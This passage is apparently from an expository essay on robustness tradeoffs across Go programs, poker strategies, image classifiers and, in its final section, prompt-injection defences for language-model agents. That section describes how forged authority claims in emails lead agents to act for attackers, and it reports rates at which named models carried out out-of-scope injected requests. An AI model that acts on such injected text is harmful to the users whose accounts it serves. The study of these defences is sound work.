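Search can correct some of the network's errors. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096 visits. The final adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so search at practical speeds is not a complete defence.

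### Must a limited player always have a weakness?

Wang and colleagues write that KataGo "must have weak spots" because perfect play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. On this view, a perfect strategy exists, but any program with limited compute has weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

A game's large number of positions does not by itself prove that a perfect program for it must be large. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough heaps, Nim has more positions than Go, yet a short calculation on the heap sizes finds a winning move whenever one exists. Nobody knows such a shortcut for Go, and there may be none. Known results on the difficulty of Go apply to boards that grow without limit, so they do not show how large a perfect program for the 19 by 19 board would have to be.

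Every program's robustness has a limit, because an attacker who uses as much training compute as the developer did can train a copy of the program, which would win half its games against the original. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the share of the developer's compute that an attacker needs. In the table, this share ranges from 5% to 26% for the attacks on KataGo's own networks and the hardened network. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack method might need less.

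The expectation that a limited player always has some weakness is therefore reasonable for Go, but it does not imply a tradeoff, in which one weakness grows when another shrinks. The evidence suggests that attacks can come to require more computing. Against the nine-round network, training from an early adversary stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, whereas similar training had broken the 2022 network at high search. Defending also took less computing than attacking in that experiment. The nine defence rounds used 282 days on one graphics processor, and the nine attack rounds used 5,114. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make KataGo require too much computing to exploit.

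Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update the program as the attacks develop. Other options are to train the program against a varied population of opponents or to use methods that aim directly at an unexploitable strategy, as researchers have done for the board game Stratego.

### A frontier that more computing cannot move

Poker, unlike Go, has hidden information. When a player bets, the opponent does not know whether the player's hand is strong or weak. How often the player bluffs therefore affects how much the player wins with strong hands, so improving one decision in isolation may make others worse.

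Rock-paper-scissors, in which the players choose without seeing each other's choices, is a small example. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose a player models the opponent as choosing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average gain against this opponent is (p − s)/4.

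Now suppose that the player wants an exploitability of at most ε. An opponent who always chooses scissors holds the player to r − p, and one who always chooses paper to s − r. Both must be at least −ε. Adding the two conditions gives p − s ≤ 2ε, and therefore

gain ≤ ε/2

Once ε exceeds 1/3, this limit would require a negative s, and a second limit, gain ≤ (1 + ε)/8, takes over.

| Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Average gain against the model | Exploitability |
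|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 1 |

The first five strategies are on the frontier. The last is below it, so a player who always chooses rock can improve one or both scores without worsening either. The frontier therefore limits every strategy, but the two scores do not add up to a fixed total. The frontier is also steep at first, so a strategy can get two thirds of the maximum gain with a third of the maximum exploitability.

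Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to find points on such a frontier in much larger games. Suppose that the opponent follows the model with probability c, and otherwise plays the best possible reply to the player's strategy. The best strategy for the player in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response, and it maximises

c × gain − (1 − c) × exploitability

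In the example, a player with c below 2/3 should choose all three options equally often. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper. Above 8/9, the player should always choose paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability gains more against the model. If one did, it would also score higher in the modified game, and the restricted Nash response would not be the best strategy there.

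Three things fix the frontier.

- **The game** sets the payoffs. Equal mixing in rock-paper-scissors wins nothing from anyone, but a near-perfect poker strategy wins from opponents who make mistakes, so the poker frontier starts above zero.
- **The opponent model** sets how much there is to win. If the opponent always chooses rock, every gain in the table is four times as large. If the opponent mixes equally, no strategy gains anything.
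- **The set of all strategies** sets what the player may do. The inequalities cover every choice of r, p and s, so a better-trained network or a faster computer cannot get past the frontier.

### The frontier in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They observed existing programs over about five million hands each and computed a best response to each program, ignoring the response's own exploitability. They then computed restricted Nash responses, choosing c so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

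| Target program | Best response: gain against target | Best response: average over eight opponents | Restricted Nash response: gain against target | Restricted Nash response: average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

A near-perfect strategy averaged 56 against the same opponents. It won only 93 from A60, a very weak program, but lost to no opponent. Every best response to another program lost to A60. Limiting the responses' exploitability removed most of these losses and only slightly reduced the gains against the stronger targets.

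The frontier in these experiments is exact only for a simplified game. The full game has about 9 × 10^17 states, which the researchers reduced to about 6 × 10^9 by grouping similar hands. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the simplified game treats as equal may win more than 100 from the same strategy. Some of the exploitability of poker programs therefore comes from limited computing power, as in Go, and adds to the exploitability that the frontier requires.

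*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) measured both gain and exploitability in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game. If c is one half, a restricted Nash response's exploitability cannot exceed its gain over the value of the game, because the player could otherwise do better by switching to perfect play. An approximate method that looks only a limited number of moves ahead rarely reached a tenth of that exploitability, but when the opponent was already close to perfect, the method's exploitability could exceed its gain. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) starts from the same modified game to develop newer methods.

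A player can also learn which opponent it faces. Johanson and colleagues used the bandit algorithm UCB to choose among four counter-strategies during a match. Against two programs that none of the counter-strategies had targeted, a set of restricted Nash responses won more than the near-perfect strategy, while a set of pure best responses did badly.

Learning does not remove the frontier if the opponent can learn too. In rock-paper-scissors, a cautious player might choose each move with equal probability for a hundred rounds, see that the opponent favours rock, and then change to paper. But the opponent loses nothing on average by favouring rock against an equal mix, so the pattern may be a trap, and the opponent can switch to scissors as soon as the player changes.

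## Image classifiers: accuracy and adversarial robustness

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as cat, ship or truck. An attacker can change the picture directly, whereas an attacker in Go has to reach a confusing position through legal moves. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, often too slightly for a person to notice.

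The usual test lets an attacker raise or lower each pixel's brightness, measured from 0 to 1, by up to a budget ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each one, so it can never exceed clean accuracy.

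The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program searches for the allowed change that increases the classifier's error most, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on accuracy for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 79.6% and 41.9%. Training on an equal mixture of changed and unchanged pictures gave 84.7% and 37.6%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust.

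### A problem in which every classifier faces the tradeoff

A better method might remove these observed tradeoffs, but Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the tradeoff is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

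Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label. This moves the mean of the average to −0.03y, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

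Let a be a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. Its clean error is pa + (1 − p)b.

Now take a positive example whose strong feature is +1. After the attack, its weak features have the same distribution as those of a negative example. The classifier cannot distinguish it from an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong. It labels those negative with probability 1 − b, so it gets the attacked example right only with probability b. By the same argument, it gets an attacked example with a misleading strong feature right with probability a. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a. If the clean error is at most δ, this is largest when a is 0 and b is δ/(1 − p), which gives

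robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

If p is 0.95 and the clean error is 1%, b can be at most 0.2, and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. A classifier can come very close to this bound by following the strong feature in one fifth of the cases where it conflicts with the average of the weak ones. The table shows other choices, assuming there are enough weak features that their average is almost always right.

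| How often the classifier follows the strong feature in a conflict | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% |
| 20% of the time | 99% | 19% |
| 80% of the time | 96% | 76% |
| Always | 95% | 95% |

The bound covers every classifier, even one whose designer knows the exact distribution, so more data or a larger network does not help. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier. But in this problem, giving up one point of clean accuracy can add 19 points of robust accuracy. The tradeoff also depends on how far the attacker can shift each feature. If the limit is 0.01, the average of the weak features still has the right sign about 97.7% of the time, and one classifier has 99.9% clean accuracy and 97.7% robust accuracy.

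### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if pictures from different classes are far enough apart. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any one pixel. Consider a classifier that assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker changes each pixel by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore gets every picture right, with or without the attack. Whether real pictures are separated in this way is an empirical question.

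Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four standard image sets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes in ImageNet).

| Image set | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes, training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to another class in the training set | Largest budget that the smaller distance allows |
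|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The figures leave out a few faulty examples, such as duplicate pictures with different labels. In all four datasets, the usual budget is less than half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to these tasks. They point out that the classes do overlap in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a Gaussian can take any value.

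However, their theorem applies to the whole distribution of pictures, and they could measure only samples. A sample from the problem with 10,000 weak features would pass the same test. Among a billion pairs of examples with different labels, even the closest pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far above the attack budget of 0.06. A nearest-member rule that had stored all those examples would classify them perfectly under attack, but no rule can classify new examples perfectly under attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between samples and distributions. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, but one cannot tell from the distances between sampled pictures whether a robust classifier exists for new ones.

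Training experiments by Yang and colleagues are better evidence that current methods have not reached any limit. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training pictures but only 43.5% on test pictures, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new pictures. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, clean accuracy on SVHN rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both scores could not have risen if the method had already been at the limit of the tradeoff. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of learning robust classifiers to generalisation.

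### A price in parameters

A classifier may exist in principle but be too complicated for a network of a given size to represent. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a limit of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a function with L = 10 outputs +1 for a picture, the picture must change by at least 0.1 before the output can fall to 0.

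Suppose that a function fits n training examples, each with d input numbers, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. If the function comes from a class with p adjustable parameters, where p no longer stands for a probability, then with high probability

L ≥ constant × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost every point. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. A function that fits them must be near +1 at some examples and near −1 at others. Since its values cluster around one average, at least one of these outputs is rare, and a random example produces it with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). One fixed function therefore fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters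 of bounded size contains only about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms, so it is unlikely to contain one that fits unless p is at least about nd/L².

MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with 470,000 parameters that fits noisy labels on data of this size has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. With 47 million parameters, the lower bound falls to 1. If the inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1, the smaller network's predictions are guaranteed only against changes of up to about 0.1, while the larger network's may be guaranteed against changes of up to about 1. A designer can therefore use more parameters to make a network smoother without losing accuracy on the training data.

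Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly attainable. Their construction places a smooth bump, whose height equals the label, around each training example. It uses n(d + 1) parameters and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. A similar construction reaches the rest of the frontier. But the function is zero outside the bumps, so it predicts nothing useful about new pictures. The theorem concerns how smoothly a function can fit the training data and does not address how well a smooth function classifies new pictures.

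The law has three main premises.

- The examples are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere qualify.
- The labels contain noise, and the function fits them more closely than the noise level. A designer can avoid the conclusion by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped.
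- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke prove that the limit on parameter size is necessary for networks with three or more layers.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) keeps the premise of noisy labels and proves versions of the law without the other two premises. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to cases that include functions with several outputs and data in which examples depend on earlier ones. It also states an explicit constant of 1/512, multiplied by how far the function's error is below the noise level. With that constant, the lower bound for the smaller MNIST network drops from 10 to less than 0.02. The law therefore describes how the required network size grows with the amount of data and its dimension, but its proven constants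 are too weak to show that a particular network is too small.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate how many parameters a network needs to classify real images robustly, though they call the estimate highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. If MNIST has 15 to 150 effective dimensions, a robust network would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

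### Measured progress

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The earlier figures come from the late-2020 RobustBench table.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
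| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together among the robust classifiers, so the 2018 method was well short of the best achievable tradeoff. The best entry's clean accuracy is within about one point of the ordinary network's, compared with a gap of nearly eight points in 2018. Much of that improvement came from extra training data. The best classifiers without any robustness requirement now have a clean accuracy close to 100%, so the loss in clean accuracy from robustness may be nearer six points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leader in April 2026 had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy.

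Robust accuracy on a leaderboard is an upper estimate, because a better attack can lower it. One entry scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but another attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

The leading classifier comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic pictures and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that combines clean and attacked pictures:

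loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. Better synthetic images reduce both B and E. With unlimited data of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and the estimate assumes that the type of network and training method stay the same. They present the estimate as a reason to look for more efficient methods instead of relying on scale.

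They then examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team classified the altered pictures and later the originals. On average, they were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered pictures. If people would have classified the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicts.

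Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid, meaning that people could no longer recognise the labelled object in them. Most were ambiguous, but 39% seemed to show an object from a different class, and the network and most of the people made the same mistake. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The human study is small, and its participants knew the purpose of the research. The attacker also altered the images to fool the network, not people. An attack aimed at human vision might succeed more often, so 90.46% probably overestimates human robustness.

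### Data, model size and training

The limit shown by the invalid pictures comes from the data and the attack budget. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, yet a change of 0.031 can make people see some pictures as another class. The regions that people would assign to each class are therefore closer together than the sampled pictures. On about 7% of the test pictures, a classifier can score as robust only by keeping a label that people would reject or doubt. Changing the network or training method cannot remove this conflict, but using a smaller budget or excluding invalid pictures from the test can.

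The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues describes another way the data could limit robust classifiers, by forcing all of them to lose some clean accuracy. Nobody has shown that natural images force such a loss at the usual perturbation budgets, and the leaderboard results suggest that any unavoidable loss on CIFAR-10 is at most a few percentage points.

Model size does not currently seem to be the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, had robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's law may not apply to many of these networks. In the runs behind the scaling formula, the networks trained on almost every image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise noisy labels. The law is more relevant to networks that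 train repeatedly on a limited set of noisy examples.

Most of the remaining gap therefore depends on training, including the amount and quality of the data. The best network is about 17 points behind the human average, whether or not the invalid pictures are counted. No theorem described here prevents a classifier from closing that gap, but the scaling formula suggests that current training methods would need an impractical amount of computation.

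## Prompt-injection defences for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's request. Prompt injection is text that someone places in this material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Unlike a fooled image classifier, which gives a wrong label, a fooled agent may send an email or pay a bill. In control terms, the injected text is a disturbance and its author is the adversary.

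*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into filters that screen what the agent reads, prompts that help the model tell instructions from data, and system designs that restrict what the agent may do. Any of them can fail by allowing an attack or by blocking something the user wanted. Three recent papers claim, from very different premises, that some failure is unavoidable.

### A wrapper and its threshold

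A wrapper is a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers with an abstract model. Let X be the set of all prompts, and let f(x) score how far the model's response to prompt x departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. The wrapper D turns each prompt x into D(x), and an ideal one would have three properties:

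- D is continuous, so it turns similar prompts into similar prompts.
- D(x) = x for every safe prompt, so ordinary users notice nothing.
- f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so every output is safe.

The theorem is that no wrapper has all three properties if f is continuous, X is connected, and X contains both safe and unsafe prompts. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets, and a set is open if every member stays in the set under small enough changes. The proof also needs a mild condition, that any two different prompts have non-overlapping neighbourhoods.

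1. The safe set is open, because f is continuous and a score below τ stays below τ after a small enough change.
2. The prompts outside the safe set cannot also form an open set, since X would then split into two open pieces. So some prompt z lies outside the safe set but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it.
3. The score of z is exactly τ. It cannot be higher, because safe prompts arbitrarily close to z have scores below τ, and it cannot be lower, because z is not safe.
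4. The wrapper leaves the safe prompts near z unchanged, so by continuity it leaves z unchanged too.
5. Therefore f(D(z)) = τ, and the third property fails.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the open question is how much the theorem implies about real defences.

Its conclusion concerns a prompt exactly at the threshold. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never lets a score exceed 0.5. It fails only because a score of exactly 0.5 is not below the threshold. If real harm starts at 0.6, this wrapper prevents all of it. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point, writing that the theorem is true but harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is a polite refusal.

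The shape of the unsafe region can make things worse. Suppose the prompts fill a plane and the unsafe ones form a disc. A continuous wrapper that leaves everything outside the disc unchanged cannot move the whole disc to its edge, just as nobody can pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. Some prompts in the disc must therefore still score above τ after wrapping.

Bhatt and colleagues give a different condition, based on steepness. An unsafe region remains if the score rises steeply enough near z compared with how fast it changes along the direction in which the wrapper moves prompts. The condition cannot hold if the score changes as fast in that direction as in any other.

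They tested this result on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, which placed prompts on a grid by how indirectly they made a request and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. One simulated wrapper moved every prompt almost at right angles to the direction that would make it safer. Afterwards 68 cells were unsafe, including the three that the theorem predicted. Other simulated wrappers broke continuity by allowing sudden jumps. With jumps of up to eight grid steps, no unsafe cell remained. The wrappers moved points on a map and did not rewrite any text, so the test is only weak evidence about real filters, but it shows how much the result depends on continuity.

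### Discrete text and the option to refuse

Real prompts are strings of characters. Under an ordinary measure of distance, such as the number of edits between two strings, any two different prompts are at least one step apart. Each prompt is therefore an open set, which makes every function on the space of prompts continuous. It also means the space is not connected, so the theorem does not apply. A wrapper that replaced every unsafe string with a harmless one and left the rest alone would have all three properties.

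Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can place any finite set of observed prompts in a connected space and extend the scores continuously across it. The theorem then holds in the larger space. However, the point z that the theorem guarantees may not correspond to any string, and an attacker can send only strings.

They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one, because it turns some unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt v and leaves v as it is. This merging is how the defence works, and it doesn't affect the sender of v. The only loss is that the model can no longer tell whether the original was u or v, so a system that needs to record attacks has to do so before the wrapper acts.

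Refusing merges prompts in this way, since the wrapper can replace every unsafe prompt with one fixed prompt that produces a polite refusal. On a connected space this replacement is discontinuous, because two nearly identical prompts on either side of the threshold get very different treatment. Software can implement such a discontinuous function, as any classifier with a cut-off does.

A designer who requires a continuous wrapper can still gain a margin by letting it alter some safe prompts. Bhatt and colleagues show that if the wrapper changes the score of safe prompts by at most ε, some prompt still scores at least τ − ε after wrapping. In the example on the line, D(x) = min(x, 0.4) changes safe scores by at most 0.1 and keeps every output at 0.4 or below. Continuous wrappers therefore do face a tradeoff, but the changes to safe prompts may be small.

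Bhatt and colleagues list the defences that their theorems do not cover:

- training the model itself to behave safely
- changing the model's architecture
- discontinuous defences, such as blocklists and classifiers
- filters on the model's output, combinations of defences, and human review
- systems that adapt their threshold
- systems with several components, some of which may reject or redirect a prompt

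This list includes most of the defences developers use. The theorem also applies to a wrapper that has the exact score of every prompt, so it does not address the main practical difficulty, recognising an attack.

### A truth that no checker can prove

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the much broader claim that any set of rules will miss some harmful prompts. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

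Vassilev argues that a policy that blocks any prompts must block infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a bad prompt with harmless text. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. It could be given the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. This statement is true for infinitely many x, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each prints at most one prompt.

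A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. It would consist of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the program has about 10,015 bits. If it ever printed an x, the accepted statement would be false, because a program of fewer than 20,000 bits would have printed x. So the checker never accepts the statement for any x, although it is true of infinitely many.

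This is a sound limit on proving how long programs must be, but a filter only has to determine whether a prompt is bad, not find the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev's definition puts every x in the proof in the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The search also has to go through those prompts in order, which a program can do only if it can identify them.

Vassilev's conclusion that every policy leaves some bad prompts unblocked does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also holds for the checker in a customer-service system that accepts ten fixed questions and blocks everything else, and if those questions are harmless, no bad prompt gets through. The conclusion may well be true of every filter that handles open-ended language, but the support for it comes from the attacks that people keep finding.

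Vassilev also proves a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. In one of its two cases, short programs can print every bad prompt. The statement about x is then false, and a checker that correctly rejects it satisfies the theorem.

Even if the conclusion is correct, it leaves open how many prompts go unblocked and how hard they are to find. There could be so few that no attacker ever finds one. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such prompts. Vassilev's recommendation that defenders keep searching for new attacks and update the policy as they find them is good advice with or without the theorem.

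### A true claim and a forged one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, start from a problem that better filtering may not solve. An email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The assistant should act only if the approval is real, but it may not be able to tell from the email alone. A defence that ignores everything in emails will also ignore genuine approvals.

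Prompt injection has been described in terms of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether information should be passed on depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what authority it is shared. An attacker who falsifies one of these, for example by claiming an approval that nobody gave, can make a harmful action look appropriate.

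The theorem in their appendix compares a state of the world in which an action is appropriate with one in which the action is inappropriate but an attacker has made the two states look the same. The agent's observation includes everything it has when it decides, such as its memory, the interaction history and the results of any checks. If the observation is the same in both states, the policy takes the action with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1 for every policy, however capable the model.

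The theorem applies only where such a pair of states exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not prove that one exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm decides whether the action is appropriate. A trusted check that distinguishes the two states removes the pair. Cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user or a look at outside records may work, though each covers only some claims. Separately from the theorem, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian forecast that ambiguous cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

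Some of their experiments show failures that the theorem does not explain. They tested two published filters on 8,400 emails in pairs. In each pair, one email claimed authority to act and the other made a neutral request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. The paired emails differed by a clause, so the observations were not identical and a better filter could have separated them.

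### The general bound on two errors

Genuine and forged messages usually look somewhat different, and a short calculation extends the theorem to that case. Let P(o) be the probability that the agent observes o when the action is legitimate, and Q(o) the probability that it observes o when an attacker has forged the circumstances. Let π(o) be the probability that the policy acts after observing o. Summing over all observations,

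wrongful allowing = Σ Q(o)π(o)

wrongful blocking = Σ P(o)(1 − π(o)) = 1 − Σ P(o)π(o)

Together they come to

1 − Σ π(o)(P(o) − Q(o))

The policy can make this as small as possible by always acting when P(o) is larger than Q(o) and never acting otherwise. The sum that remains is then the total of P(o) − Q(o) over the observations that are more likely in the legitimate case. Statisticians call this total the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV. It is 0 if the two cases produce the same observations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same observation. So every policy satisfies

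wrongful allowing + wrongful blocking ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

and the policy just described reaches equality. With a distance of 0, this becomes the result of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

Suppose an agent can judge a refund request only by whether it matches the sender's usual style. Genuine requests match 60% of the time and forged ones 40% of the time, so the total variation distance between them is 0.2, and the rates of rejecting genuine requests and accepting forged ones add up to at least 0.8.

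| Policy | Wrongful allowing | Wrongful blocking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never pay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay if the style matches | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pay if it matches, and half the time if it does not | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Pay one matching request in eight, and no others | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.975 |

In the last row, the company tolerates at most 5% of forged requests getting through, so the agent must block at least 92.5% of genuine ones. The general bound is lower, at 75%, and other evidence with the same distance could reach it. For example, a mark that appears on 25% of genuine requests and 5% of forged ones also has a distance of 0.2, and an agent that accepts only marked requests blocks 75% of genuine ones. The distance fixes the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, but the full frontier depends on P and Q.

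A verification channel lets the agent look up each approval in the company's own register, which contains 95% of the genuine approvals and, because of occasional mix-ups, entries that seem to match 1% of the forged ones. If the register's errors are unrelated to style, the distance between the combined observations rises to 0.94 and the minimum sum of the two error rates falls to 0.06. The best policy follows the register and ignores style, wrongly blocking 5% of genuine requests and paying 1% of forged ones.

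The attacker also influences the distance by choosing which forgeries to send. If forgers learn to match the sender's style 60% of the time, the distance for style alone drops to 0 and the sum returns to 1 for every policy. The distance with the register stays at 0.94 because outsiders cannot write to the register. Security depends on the distance to the most convincing forgery the attacker can produce, so evidence the attacker does not control is much more useful than evidence that merely correlates with honesty today.

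Tests can show whether an agent's error rate has reached the floor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user delegated one kind of task to an assistant and a later message asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier messages to go by, and 7.0% when it had a history of legitimate requests. With the history, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three models carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests with or without the history.

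The history therefore served as extra evidence, reducing one error without increasing the other much. Given the same evidence as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro made over three times as many errors of one kind and about as many of the other, so they were well above the floor. Nobody had disguised the requests in this test, however, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early messages could turn the history into a weakness.

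### Limiting what untrusted text can change

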